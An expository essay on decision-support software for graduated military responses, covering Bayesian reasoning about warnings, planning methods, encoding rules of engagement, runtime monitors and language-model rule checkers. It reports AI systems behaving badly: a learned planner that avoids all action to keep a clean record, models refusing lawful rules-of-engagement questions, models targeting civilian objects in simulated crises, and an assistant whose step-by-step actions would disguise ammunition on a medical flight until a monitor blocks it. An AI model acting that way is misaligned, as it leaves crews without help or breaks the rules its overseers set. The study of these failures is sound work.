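### Why finding out comes first

The first steps of a graduated response mostly gather information. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), a study of planning methods, proves that information never has a negative expected value, setting aside the drawbacks of getting it, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Those drawbacks may be substantial, though. A query takes time and occupies a radio operator, and switching on a fire-control radar may provoke the pilot. Gathering information is worthwhile as long as there is time to use the answer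 and some possible answer would change what the crew does.

A large change in belief may not be enough. Suppose the captain considers an attack 10% likely and would consider force only above 60%. Harmless pilots fail to answer a query 10% of the time, and attackers fail to answer 80% of the time. If this pilot doesn't answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.1}\approx 47\%.$$

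The estimate has more than quadrupled, but the captain still holds fire, just as if the pilot had replied. If the pilot then ignores a warning with the same odds of going unanswered as the first message, the estimate rises to 88%. Only the two messages together could have raised it past 60%.

A system that looked only one step ahead would therefore give the first query no value and might leave it out. Similarly, according to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), planning programs tend to devote too little effort to evaluating information-gathering actions, because these delay the reward for finishing the task.

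The 88% also depends on the two silences being independent. If the pilot's radio is broken, or tuned to another frequency, the second silence was certain after the first and adds no evidence. The crew would learn more by changing the channel, asking a nearby ship or sending a fighter to look. A system that counts unanswered calls as separate pieces of evidence could lead a crew to shoot down an airliner with a faulty radio.

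### When to skip a step

A late detection may leave no time for the full series. Suppose the radar first picks up an aircraft at 25 miles, closing at 960 knots. It has already passed the distances set for the query and both warnings, and the last decision is about 19 seconds away. A single warning that identifies the ship and tells the pilot to turn away would be a better use of that time than the query, which a system that kept strictly to the planned order would recommend. Even then, the pilot may have no chance to comply before the crew has to decide.

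Some steps can also run in parallel. One sailor can transmit a warning while another prepares to jam the aircraft's radar, but the Track Priority List was based on the assumption that one action had to end before the next began. The system should put steps in sequence only when they need the same person or equipment, or when the result of one determines whether to take the next.

The system should also drop a step that no longer serves a purpose. If the aircraft has fired a missile at the ship, asking about the pilot's intentions would only delay the defence.

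When the system skips a warning, it needs to record that no warning was sent. A pilot who never received a warning hasn't ignored one, so the missing step can't count as evidence of hostile intent. A single "Missed" label is too vague, because it could mean that the crew sent no warning or that they sent one and nobody clicked the button to log it. The record should separate "not sent", "sent, no reply" and "answered". A late detection may also be the fault of the ship's own radar, in which case the jump to a later step is not evidence of the pilot's intent.

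### When to step back down

If the aircraft turns away at 35 miles, after the first warning, the range grows and the formula no longer gives a meaningful time for the second. The system should then withdraw the remaining steps and prompt the crew to reverse earlier ones still in effect, by switching off the fire-control radar or returning the close-in gun to manual control. A plan that lists actions only for an approaching track would leave out these reversals.

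The thresholds for stepping down should differ from those for stepping up. If an aircraft circles between 29 and 31 miles away, a single threshold at 30 would make the recommendation for a second warning appear and disappear repeatedly. A designer might keep the recommendation until the aircraft is beyond 35 miles or has been moving away for a full minute. Even then, the crew should check for a new track separating from the aircraft, because a pilot may turn away after launching a missile.

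Written rules can make a system favor restraint. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets rules for an automated checkpoint. The system must identify unknown vehicles and people before escalating, and attempt de-escalation before containment or force. If intent is ambiguous, it defaults to defensive monitoring. This is often sensible at a checkpoint, but a ship's crew with 19 seconds left needs to know how long the default remains safe.

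Small steps may also be dangerous. *A Gray Zone Challenge*, by Elder and Levis, adapts a set of principles for controlling escalation between states. Two of these are that distinct, easily recognised thresholds are safer than limits of degree, and that a gradual slide from crisis to war is more likely to get out of control than a clear transition. Range thresholds are limits of degree, and a pilot can't see any difference between 41 and 39 miles. A warning can make the threshold recognisable by naming it and telling the pilot what to do. The principles concern governments, so they apply to a single ship and aircraft only by analogy.

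### Ways of generating the recommendation

The TADMUS prototype took its steps from a plan that officers had agreed on in advance. Other methods calculate the next step or learn it from simulated encounters.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Agreed actions and ranges for each type of contact | The entry that applies |
| Expert rules | Experts' rules and an order of precedence | The rules behind the recommendation |
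| Weapon assignment | A list of threats and the chance that each shot works | The expected result of each allocation |
| Planning under uncertainty | Probabilities for what the contact is and how it may respond, and a cost for each outcome | The estimated probabilities and the expected cost of each step |
| Learned policy | A simulator, a score to maximise and many practice runs | Often only the recommendation, unless designers add an explanation |

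**Fixed tables** work best when the right action is obvious once the facts are known. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, distinguish routine decisions, which a machine could take over, from complex ones, which it can only support. Between these are decisions that will become obvious once a missing fact arrives. For these, a machine can at least keep the commander from missing the decision point. An approaching aircraft involves all three kinds of decision. It is easy to calculate when to query the pilot, but a fixed table can't determine what it means if the pilot doesn't answer.

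A known table can also influence an opponent. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) discusses graded systems such as the US military's force protection conditions, which tie security measures to threat levels, as a way to commit to a response and so show resolve. But an opponent who knows that the second warning comes at 30 miles can avoid it by turning back at 31 miles each day. Tables also fail when a contact fits none of the listed types, or when several contacts need the same crew members at once.

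**Expert rules** can combine more conditions than a table, but they may conflict. Suppose a car that may contain civilians speeds towards the automated checkpoint. One of the checkpoint's rules limits the system to observing and reporting when civilians may be present. Another calls for attempting de-escalation, which could include a warning. The designers settled this conflict by giving the second rule a higher priority, but they would have to foresee every such conflict. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* instead turns expert judgements into numerical weights, and presents speed and ease of development as the advantages. Weights avoid outright contradictions, but a high score on one factor can outweigh a condition that should have been absolute.

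**Weapon-target assignment** is the problem of dividing a limited number of weapons among several threats. If a single shot fails to stop threat $i$ with probability $q_i$, the threat survives $x_i$ independent shots with probability $q_i^{x_i}$. A simple version chooses the shots to minimise

$$\sum_i v_i\,q_i^{x_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the damage that threat $i$ would do. Static versions make the whole allocation at once, while dynamic versions revise it between rounds of fire. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes exact methods as impractical for large, realistic allocations for this reason.

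Simple rules can come close to the best answer. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who fires a fixed number of shots each round, sees which threats survive, and fires again until a deadline, such as the last chance to intercept. Spreading the shots evenly is optimal when all threats are equally hard to stop, or when the defender has only two shots per round.

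Their model also shows that checking the result of the first shots before firing again can improve the defense. Suppose two missiles are approaching and each shot has a 70% chance of stopping one. Firing four shots at once, two at each missile, stops both about 83% of the time. Firing one at each, checking the result and then using the other two on any missile that remains raises this to about 92%. The defender uses no more ammunition but needs time for the second round.

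This kind of model isn't suitable for the early steps of a graduated response. Chen and colleagues assume that every contact is a threat, and their defender has to fire every available shot in every round, so it can't query a contact or wait. The method becomes useful once the captain has decided to engage.

**Planning under uncertainty** can cover the whole series of responses, from a query to an engagement. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner can't observe the true situation, such as whether an aircraft is an airliner or an attacker, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates them after every observation. It then looks for the actions with the best expected result over several steps. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) applies this to cyber defence, where the defender has to infer the attacker's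 progress from network measurements.

The number of possible futures grows very fast as the system plans further ahead. With six actions and four possible observations after each, five steps produce 24⁵, or almost eight million, sequences. Without the observations, they produce 7,776. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) therefore ignore observations where they would improve the expected result only slightly. The researchers prove a limit on how much this can worsen the expected result, and their planner outperformed others on several standard test problems.

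Even with faster computing, someone has to estimate how often an attacker would answer a radio call, and to rate the destruction of an airliner and the loss of a warship on the same scale. Two captains could reasonably choose different figures and get different recommendations for the same track. The calculation at least makes the disagreement visible, because an officer can change a figure and see whether the recommendation changes.

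**Learned policies** improve through practice in a simulator. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a program to choose targets for four weapons defending three zones against 50 drones. Across 500 simulated attacks, the drones caused 40.7% of the maximum possible damage when the program chose targets and 52.1% when a hand-written rule chose them based on distance, explosive power and the value of each zone.

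The program learned a narrow task. Drones followed preset paths, and the score counted only damage to the zones. Every drone in the simulation was hostile, so the program never had to learn when to hold fire. Palmas intends the program to advise human operators and leaves decoys, better explanations and field trials to future work.

A learned policy can include restraint if the designers make it an option. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained programs to plan air strikes, with standing down as one possible plan. The missions had limits, including bringing crewed aircraft home and staying out of closed airspace. The program trained without the limits scored highest but broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. The best program trained with them had an estimated violation rate of at most 5% in all five test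 scenarios.

Averages can hide failures in this kind of test. Bagci and colleagues give the example of a plan that never breaks a limit in one situation and breaks it 10% of the time in another. If the two situations are equally common, the plan meets a requirement that the average violation rate be no more than 5%, even though every violation happens in the second situation. Similarly, a system for ships could do well on average because it worked in empty seas, while making most of its mistakes near busy air routes.

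A clean safety record can also mislead, because a system can earn one by never acting. It takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time. A program that learns to avoid anything risky may never collect those trials, and it then stands down every time, even if a safe and more useful plan exists. Similarly, a ship's system that always recommended more watching would get a perfect score on any test that counted only wrongful engagements.

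## Putting rules of engagement into the software

A well-timed step can still break the rules of engagement (ROE), so the designers of the TADMUS prototype also had to decide how to show the rules to the officer. Early trials had suggested that crews needed help. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, counted the errors that an expert observer noted while ten teams handled simulated encounters in the Persian Gulf. Among nearly 150 errors, teams failed nine times to take the response the rules called for, failed eleven times to inform higher authority, and issued warnings late ten times. A display of the rules would do little to prevent another 33 errors, in which teams lost track of the overall situation.

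### A table of rules, or a hidden "Engage"

Rummel showed the 16 officers two designs. In both, the sample rules allowed an engagement if the aircraft was hostile, approaching, already warned and within 25 nautical miles. One design listed these four conditions in a small table inside the Response Manager and ticked each one the aircraft met. The other built them into the response plan, so that "Engage" did not appear until all four were true.

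The table keeps the rules available to an officer who rejects the recommended plan. It may also help under stress, when people can keep less in mind. But people under stress tend to watch whatever is changing on a screen, and they may stop noticing a fixed box. Building the rules into the plan avoids this problem, at least for an officer who follows the plan, but it makes the advice depend on the crew's record-keeping. If a sailor transmits a warning and nobody clicks "Done", the system still treats the aircraft as unwarned and withholds "Engage".

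Eighty percent of the officers preferred the separate table (p = .013). In the list layout that most of them liked, they also rated the table more useful than the built-in rules, but that difference could have been chance (p = .146). Rummel could not usefully compare the commanding officers with the tactical action officers, because the tactical action officers' preferences varied too much. The officers judged still pictures, so the study can't show which design leads to better decisions.

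### The checklist dilemma

The reasons for the preference are clearer in the officers' comments than in the numbers. Rummel filed some of the comments under "Checklist Dilemma". One officer said that the Navy trains tactical action officers not to treat the rules as a checklist. A commanding officer called the rules "incompatible with digital thinking" because the rules then in force contained no numbers, while a captain's own battle orders did. Others thought the rules did work as a checklist when an engagement was near, because the conditions had to be met before anyone could shoot, even though meeting them did not give permission.

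These views can be reconciled. A checklist is good at showing that a necessary condition is missing, but it becomes dangerous when a full set of ticks looks like a sufficient reason to fire. Several officers disliked the ticks for this reason, and one of them could imagine someone explaining afterwards, "I shot because the system said so". Another remarked that a captain often checks the rules and then holds fire because of some overriding concern. The built-in design arguably makes the problem worse, since the sudden appearance of "Engage" acts as a single tick for all the conditions at once.

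Rummel agreed to remove the ticks, but pointed out that the system would still have to track the conditions to show each rule only when it mattered. Two officers had asked for the engagement rules to appear only once engagement became an option. Rummel concluded that the rules should stay visible beside the plan, but not as a checklist. Real rules would be much harder to fit in. The researchers had written simple, concrete rules for their experiments, but one officer said real ones usually run to several pages.

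### A sudden attack

The built-in design works in a slow encounter and fails in a fast one. Let $H$ mean that the aircraft is hostile, $A$ that it is approaching, $W$ that the crew has warned it, and $R$ that it is within 25 miles. The system shows "Engage" only if

$$H \wedge A \wedge W \wedge R,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and".

Suppose an aircraft fires a missile at the ship from 30 miles away before anyone has warned it. $W$ and $R$ are false, so the system withholds "Engage". The US standing rules permit force at once, because the launch is a hostile act and the rules call for a warning only when time and circumstances allow. The missile also appears as a new track, and its $W$ would stay false until it hit the ship, because nobody can warn a missile. The crew could still fire, but they would have to overrule their display when they had the least time to work out why it hadn't recommended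 engaging.

An exception repairs this. Let $K$ mean that the track has committed a hostile act or is an incoming weapon, $I$ that the captain judges it to show hostile intent, and $N$ that there is no time for a warning. The system now shows "Engage" if

$$(H \wedge A \wedge W \wedge R)\ \vee\ K\ \vee\ (I \wedge N),$$

where $\vee$ means "or".

With the exception in place, a false report of a missile launch bypasses every condition that protects an airliner. Suppose that out of 100,000 tracks, one attacks without warning and the sensors wrongly report attacks by ten others. The exception would apply eleven times, ten of them by mistake. The original rule would have held back the recommendation in those ten cases, at least until the crew had sent a warning.

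The last part of the formula depends on the captain, who has to enter $I$ because the system can't determine it. The system then recommends engaging because the captain has already concluded that the aircraft is about to attack, so the advice adds little except a reminder that time is short. The captain might still take "Engage" as independent support for that conclusion.

More conditions also mean more cases to test. Four conditions that are each true or false have 16 combinations, and seven have 128. If each can also be unknown, which is normal at sea, seven conditions have 2,187 combinations.

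### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Deontic logic offers a more orderly way to write such rules. It expresses what someone may do (a permission), must do (an obligation) and must not do (a prohibition, which is an obligation not to do something). *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a policy language that separates strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible rules, which apply "normally" but can give way to other rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses a related logic made up of facts, rules, and a ranking that determines which rule applies when two conflict.

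To encode the sample rules, a programmer first splits them into facts that a sensor or a person can supply. The programmer then chooses a default for cases that no rule covers, writes each exception as a separate rule, and ranks the rules. An invented set might look like this:

| Rule | When it applies | Engaging is | Outranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Always | Prohibited | Nothing |
| Warned aircraft | Hostile, approaching, warned and within 25 miles | Permitted | Default |
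| Self-defence | The track has attacked | Permitted | Default |
| Airliner | The crew has identified the track as an airliner | Prohibited | Warned aircraft |

For the fighter that fires from 30 miles, the default and self-defence rules both apply. Self-defence ranks higher, so engaging is permitted. But if the crew has identified a track as an airliner and a sensor then reports that the aircraft has launched a missile, the self-defence and airliner rules conflict, and the table doesn't rank one above the other. A cautious program would draw no conclusion and display the conflict.

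Finding this conflict between rules in testing is useful because the captain and a military lawyer can then discuss whether the identification or the launch report is more likely to be wrong. A programmer who ranked one rule above the other just to clear an error message would be setting policy on when to shoot at an apparent airliner.

Obligations can also conflict. For example, a crew may have to warn an approaching aircraft while under orders to keep radio silence. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the conditions that override each obligation and states formally which obligations can't hold together, such as opening and closing the same door. The logic in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* can attach a second obligation that applies if someone breaks the first. This suits reporting rules, such as a requirement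 to inform the senior officer before engaging or, failing that, immediately afterwards.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known program for checking the use of force against such rules is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed robots in the late 2000s. It is a separate component between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works in five steps:

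1. It turns sensor data and mission details into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It retrieves the rules that are currently active. The law of war is in one store and the mission's ROE are in another.
3. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them.
4. It looks for at least one rule that calls for the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none. The designers call such a rule an obligation, but here it works as an authorisation.
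5. It searches for a weapon and release point that keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, it informs the operator and the planning software which rule was responsible.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The figures for weapons and acceptable harm were hypothetical, and the designers assumed that future sensors would identify targets accurately.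 The demonstrations therefore tested whether the program applied its rules, but not whether it could tell soldiers from civilians.

A decision-support system could use the same filter on its recommendations. The prohibitions would transfer fairly easily, but the authorisations would not. Rules such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" apply in a war with a known enemy. In a peacetime encounter, authority to fire usually depends on a hostile act or hostile intent, and nobody can enter either in advance as a fact about the aircraft.

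The governor also needs evidence before it can apply a prohibition. If the cemetery is missing from the drone's map, the funeral looks like any other gathering of soldiers inside the permitted zone. It isn't clear how close the design came to being used. When the technology writer Paul Hyman covered it, Arkin could not say whether the US Department of Defense intended to adopt it.

### Machine-readable rules and monitors

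Recent projects put rules of engagement in files that different programs can read. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes one for an assistant for planning coalition drone missions. The file prohibits autonomous use of force, requires the assistant to refer the choice of targets upward, and records every override in a log that nobody can alter. The example shows that one format can hold such rules, including those of several countries, but not that a planner will apply them correctly.

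In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that checks what a language-model assistant tries to do. ("V&V" means verification and validation.) The monitor splits each written clause into conditions about place, time and the meaning of text. It then tries every proposed action on a copy of the situation before allowing the real one.

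The main example is a rule that an aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. An assistant obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list. The cargo field still contains only the word "cargo", but a note further down mentions ammunition. The assistant then requests permission for the aircraft to cross the line. Each request looks acceptable on its own, but the monitor blocks the crossing because it takes into account the earlier marking, the aircraft's destination and the note.

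In simulations, a planner that did not account for the rules broke them in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After the monitor rejected an action, about four out of five missions still reached an outcome that complied with the rules. This is strong evidence that software can enforce rules about sequence, location and documents. However, such a monitor can check only actions that pass through it. A warship's captain may order a warning or an engagement by voice, and the monitor would have no record of the order unless someone entered it or another console sent it.

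The software must also handle missing information carefully. Kekatos and colleagues treat a condition about an object with no recorded location as false, so that a document that doesn't exist yet can't count as being in the wrong place. Under the same convention, software checking a condition such as "there is an airliner near the target" would treat an undetected airliner as absent. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) describes a civilian system for checking building plans that offers a better model for this case. The system records a fact it couldn't find as "missing" and a fact that contradicts the rule as "violated", and a fluent explanation can't change either result to a pass.

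### Language models as checkers

A language model can read rules in ordinary English, which would spare programmers much of the work of encoding them. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tried this in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), using the simulated checkpoint whose rules favour de-escalation. Each rule has a number, such as ROE-02 for the identity check. When a command arrives, a search program finds the three rules with the most similar wording. A language model uses those rules to draft a plan, and a second check approves or rejects it.

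The researchers gave the same ten commands to four small models. Gemma-2B succeeded every time and took 4.2 seconds on average from command to completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight commands according to the checker, but on only seven when the researchers required every action and rule to be exactly right. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, failing every command in the categories for unknown vehicles, simultaneous events and policy conflicts.

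Ten successes are weak evidence. Even if the commands had been a random sample of real ones, a model that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. One of the commands designed to break a rule ordered every device to the east gate, which would have left the other gates unwatched. That command fairly tests whether the model obeys a rule, but obeying the rule is much easier than judging whether a driver intends an attack.

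The second check is also not fully independent, because it uses the same language model with different instructions. If the model misinterprets a rule when it writes the plan, it may make the same mistake when it checks the plan. Neither check receives a rule that the search program has missed. A rule about ambulances might share few words with an alert about an "unknown vehicle approaching the west gate", and so might not be among the three given to the model.

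*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of the rules more broadly, giving 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B was near the bottom at 81.1%. Newer models might well score higher. The models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at resolving ambiguity or applying proportionality.

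Some models also refused to answer up to 1.7% of the questions, apparently because words like "engage" and "hostile intent" set off their safety filters. A checker that refuses questions containing such words would fail when the crew most needed it.

A model that scores well on these questions may still break the rules when it gives advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also tested GPT-4o, along with two other models, in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checker that looks for conflicts with the rules, flags uncertainty and refers doubtful cases to a person. This is sensible, but the checker needs its own test with realistic plans, including lawful and urgent ones.

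### What resists encoding

Hostile intent is the hardest condition to encode because, under the US standing rules, no list of actions will always define it. A programmer can encode indicators, such as a descent towards the ship or silence after a warning, but adding them up produces only another threat rating, which does not establish intent. Kekatos and colleagues faced a similar problem with their medical flight, because whether misusing the marking amounts to perfidy, a form of treachery that the law of war forbids, depends on intent. Their monitor does not assess intent and blocks the flight because of its cargo, marking and route.

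Software can treat proportionality as a calculation, but choosing the numbers is difficult. Arkin's governor used a table that set the importance of a target, from 1 to 5, against four levels of expected harm. A target of importance 2 could justify "low" harm but not "medium". Someone has to decide where "low" ends and why the target deserves a 2. The table also applies the law-of-war test, which concerns how much civilian harm an attack may cause. In self-defence, proportionality concerns how much force the defence requires, so the table would be the wrong test for a peacetime encounter.

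When rules of engagement are classified, the people who write, test and operate the software may not have clearance to read every annex. If a secret restriction removes a recommendation without explanation, the operator may think the system has failed. But if the display shows that a restriction exists, it also reveals this to an allied officer at the next console.

A single result is misleading when partners have different rules, and one of Rummel's officers said that separate sets of rules for different countries were not uncommon. It is safer for the system to check each country's rules separately and label the results, although this takes up space on a crowded screen. Applying the strictest set to everyone would hide options that a US captain has under the national right of self-defence, while applying the broadest set would lead the system to recommend actions that an allied captain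 has no authority to take.

### Showing what the software can't settle

The software is still useful because many violations are clear. A system can check whether headquarters has reserved the use of fire-control radar, whether a track is inside neutral airspace, or whether the captain has put a weapon on hold. It can also detect when an officer has designated a track that the crew identified as friendly ten minutes earlier. Most of these checks need only a current list of orders, a map and a record of the track.

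For the rest, the display can show which questions are still open. Suppose a display for an approaching aircraft looked like this:

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Met | Range has fallen for three minutes |
| Within 25 miles | Met | 19 miles |
| Warned | Not met | Crew has sent a query but no warning |
| Airliner nearby | Unknown | No data from the air-traffic link |
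| Hostile intent | Captain to judge | Descending; no reply; civilian code |

This display keeps the advantage of the officers' preferred table but drops the ticks. It shows the captain that the crew can still send a warning and restore the link, and that the evidence about intent conflicts. In a sudden attack, the system could keep the other lines visible and add one stating that it had detected a launch and that the rules do not require a warning first.

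A clear prohibition could justify removing a recommendation, as long as the system shows the reason and the captain can restore it. If a condition for permission is unmet, the system should usually add a note instead, since the condition may not apply in self-defence. But an officer who sees four conditions marked as met and a fifth marked "captain to judge" may treat the fifth as a formality, which would be a milder form of the checklist dilemma. Only trials with crews could show how often this happens.

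### Procedures and required entries

Standing operating procedures (SOPs) are easier to encode than rules of engagement because they mostly specify who reports what to whom. A system can remind the crew that a report is due, fill in the track's position and block incomplete reports.

Required entries could prevent a particularly dangerous error. In one scenario that Hutchins and Kowalski analysed, team members repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one, both in passing information and in giving orders. A rules check on the wrong aircraft is useless. Suppose an officer must enter a bearing as well as a track number, and orders a warning to track 7013 at bearing 045. If the system shows 7013 at bearing 210, it can prompt the officer to clarify which aircraft they mean before anyone transmits. Hutchins and Kowalski also recorded reports that left out the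 track number or bearing, so the form would have to require both.

Procedures can depend on judgement too. Hutchins and Kowalski found no clear guideline for when a captain had to inform the officer in tactical command, although a captain could clearly do so too late. One of Rummel's officers wanted to remove reports from the Track Priority List so that it covered only weapons and engagement. Rummel disagreed because the prototype was meant for ambiguous situations long before an engagement, when a report may bring information from another ship. Another officer suggested replacing "engage" with "request permission to engage", which would include the procedure in the step's name and make the system's advice harder to mistake for an order.

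### Updating the rules

Rules of engagement can change while a ship is tracking an aircraft. Suppose the crew warns an aircraft at 13:58 under rules that require one warning, and a new order requiring two takes effect at 14:00. At 14:01 the system should recommend a second warning, but it should not mark the crew as having broken the rules at 13:58. The system therefore needs to keep both versions of the rules, with the time each took effect.

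*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework for AI systems that would check each act against the law in force at that moment, and lists empirical testing as future work. The checker for building plans already separates its rules from its results. Each rule has a permanent identifier and a plain-language version for reviewers, and the system records exactly which documents it checked. Arkin's design kept the mission's ROE apart from the law of war so that staff could change the ROE for each mission, but changing the law-of-war store required permission from two people.

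An update also has to reach everyone. If one ship has loaded the new order and a nearby ship has not, their systems may give different advice about the same aircraft, and each crew may think the other is wrong. Displaying the version number and the time of the last update would help them find the cause quickly. Before loading a new version, the staff could run it on stored encounters and review every recommendation that changes. This might show, for example, that a rule meant to protect fishing boats also delays the response to a missile.

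### The record for later review

One of Rummel's officers suggested adding a time to each action and printing the list as a report, which Rummel thought would be useful in an operational system. Later designs record more. The checkpoint system of Solanki and colleagues logs its instructions, actions, acknowledgements and position data. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) requires every command to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command and every recommendation to be traceable to its data. The proposal is for the Brazilian armed forces and is still untested.

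A useful log entry for a graduated response would contain the recommendation, the version of the rules, the status of each condition and the name of whoever accepted or rejected the advice. It should preserve the original data. If a ship's radar showed an aircraft descending and investigators later learn that it was climbing, the log has to keep the radar data unchanged. US forces judge a threat on the facts they know at the time, so a corrected track would make the captain's decision look worse than it was.

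The log will still omit details such as a lookout's shout or the captain's memory of a similar aircraft last week unless someone adds them. The prospect of review may also change behaviour during the encounter. Arkin told Hyman he hoped a message to military lawyers for later review would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements. But if only rejections attract questions, captains could become reluctant to reject the system's advice. Investigators should therefore examine accepted recommendations as closely as overrides, and the system should prompt for a reason in both cases after the encounter.

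## Warnings, non-lethal measures and counter-drone defence

A crew watching a contact can hail it, show that they have seen it, block its path or interfere with its equipment before deciding whether to shoot. Soldiers guarding a road have similar choices. These steps may persuade a harmless contact to turn away, and its reaction helps the defender judge whether it is dangerous. But these steps can also injure innocent people or provoke a nervous opponent into firing first.

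| Step | What the reaction may show | How the step can provoke or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Radio query | Who the contact claims to be, and whether it can hear | Does little direct harm, but reveals that the defender is watching |
| Warning | Whether the contact obeys a clear demand | The wrong aircraft may turn if the message gives a vague position |
| Fire-control radar | Whether a military pilot breaks off | Looks like preparation for a missile launch |
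| Manoeuvre | Whether the contact changes course to follow | Can cause a collision or look like an attack |
| Warning shot | Whether the contact stops once the danger is obvious | Can hit someone, or make people flee or shoot back |
| Dazzler (a bright light or laser) | Whether a driver or pilot responds to a visible signal | Can damage eyes at close range or cause a crash |
| Acoustic device | Whether people obey a loud spoken message | Can damage hearing at close range |
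| Jamming | Whether the contact depends on a radio link or radar | Disrupts other users, and may block the contact's reply |

A contact's failure to react to a warning is useful evidence only if the contact could have noticed the warning. Airliners don't carry receivers that detect fire-control radar, so an airliner will fly on when a ship illuminates it. Fighters usually do carry them. Illumination therefore does little to help the crew identify an airliner, which they most want to spare, and it puts the most pressure on a fighter pilot, who is best able to shoot back.

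Course changes are better evidence of intent for boats than for aircraft. A ship making 30 knots moves 2.5 nautical miles in five minutes, so a motorboat that changes course twice to keep pointing at the ship is probably following it. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles in the same time, and a slight turn towards the ship may be a routine correction or a radar error.

Warning shots are easy to misunderstand. A driver may hear the shot without seeing who fired it and accelerate to escape. If the bullet hits someone, investigators may be unable to tell where the soldier was aiming, as in the Somali case Martins described.

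Dazzlers and acoustic devices can give a clearer warning than a shout and are less dangerous than a bullet, but only at the right distance. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but a laser designed to dazzle a driver at 200 metres may still injure an eye at 10 metres. A system that recommends either type of device should check its minimum safe distance as well as its maximum useful distance, and withdraw the recommendation once the contact is too close.

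### What silence shows

The earlier example of an unanswered query began with a captain who considered an attack unlikely. Suppose instead that the captain thinks a contact is as likely to be hostile as not, and that 90% of attackers and 30% of civilians would fail to answer. After one unanswered call, the probability that the contact is hostile is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=75\%.$$

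An attacker is three times as likely as a civilian to stay silent after a warning, so each independent silence triples the odds that the person is an attacker. Starting from even odds, one silence makes them 3 to 1 and a second makes them 9 to 1, a 90% probability.

The odds triple a second time only if the civilian has a fresh chance to answer. Suppose the silent civilians miss both calls because they can't hear the channel, as happened with some of the warnings the USS Vincennes sent to an Iranian airliner in 1988. If the silent attackers would also ignore the second call, the second silence adds no information and the probability stays at 75%. If one in ten of those attackers would have answered the second call, the probability falls to 73%.

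Most cases lie in between. If 65% of the civilians who missed the first call would also miss the second, two unanswered calls give about 81%. A system should therefore log the channel of every call.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A starting estimate of 50% is already alarming, and suits a contact that has given other grounds for suspicion. If only one track in 1,000 is an attacker, two independent failures to respond raise the probability that a track is an attacker to 0.9%.

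A clearer warning makes silence more informative. If only 3% of civilians would ignore it, instead of 30%, a single failure to respond raises the probability that a contact is hostile from 50% to 97%. This is a good reason to use a light or a loudspeaker when a radio call has failed. An answer is also evidence, but it doesn't prove innocence, because attackers can lie. With the original figures, a contact that answers the first call still has a 12.5% chance of being hostile.

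### Weighing the two mistakes

A captain also needs to decide how high the probability must be before firing. Let $p$ be the probability that the contact is hostile, $C_F$ the cost of hitting an innocent contact, and $C_M$ the cost of sparing an attacker. Engaging has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and holding fire has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Engaging is the better choice only if

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

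If hitting an innocent contact is nine times as bad as sparing an attacker, the threshold for firing is a 90% probability that the contact is hostile. Two unanswered warnings raise the captain's estimate to exactly 90% if the silences are independent evidence, and at that point firing and holding fire have equal expected harm. The estimate stays well below 90% if both warnings went out on a channel the civilian can't hear.

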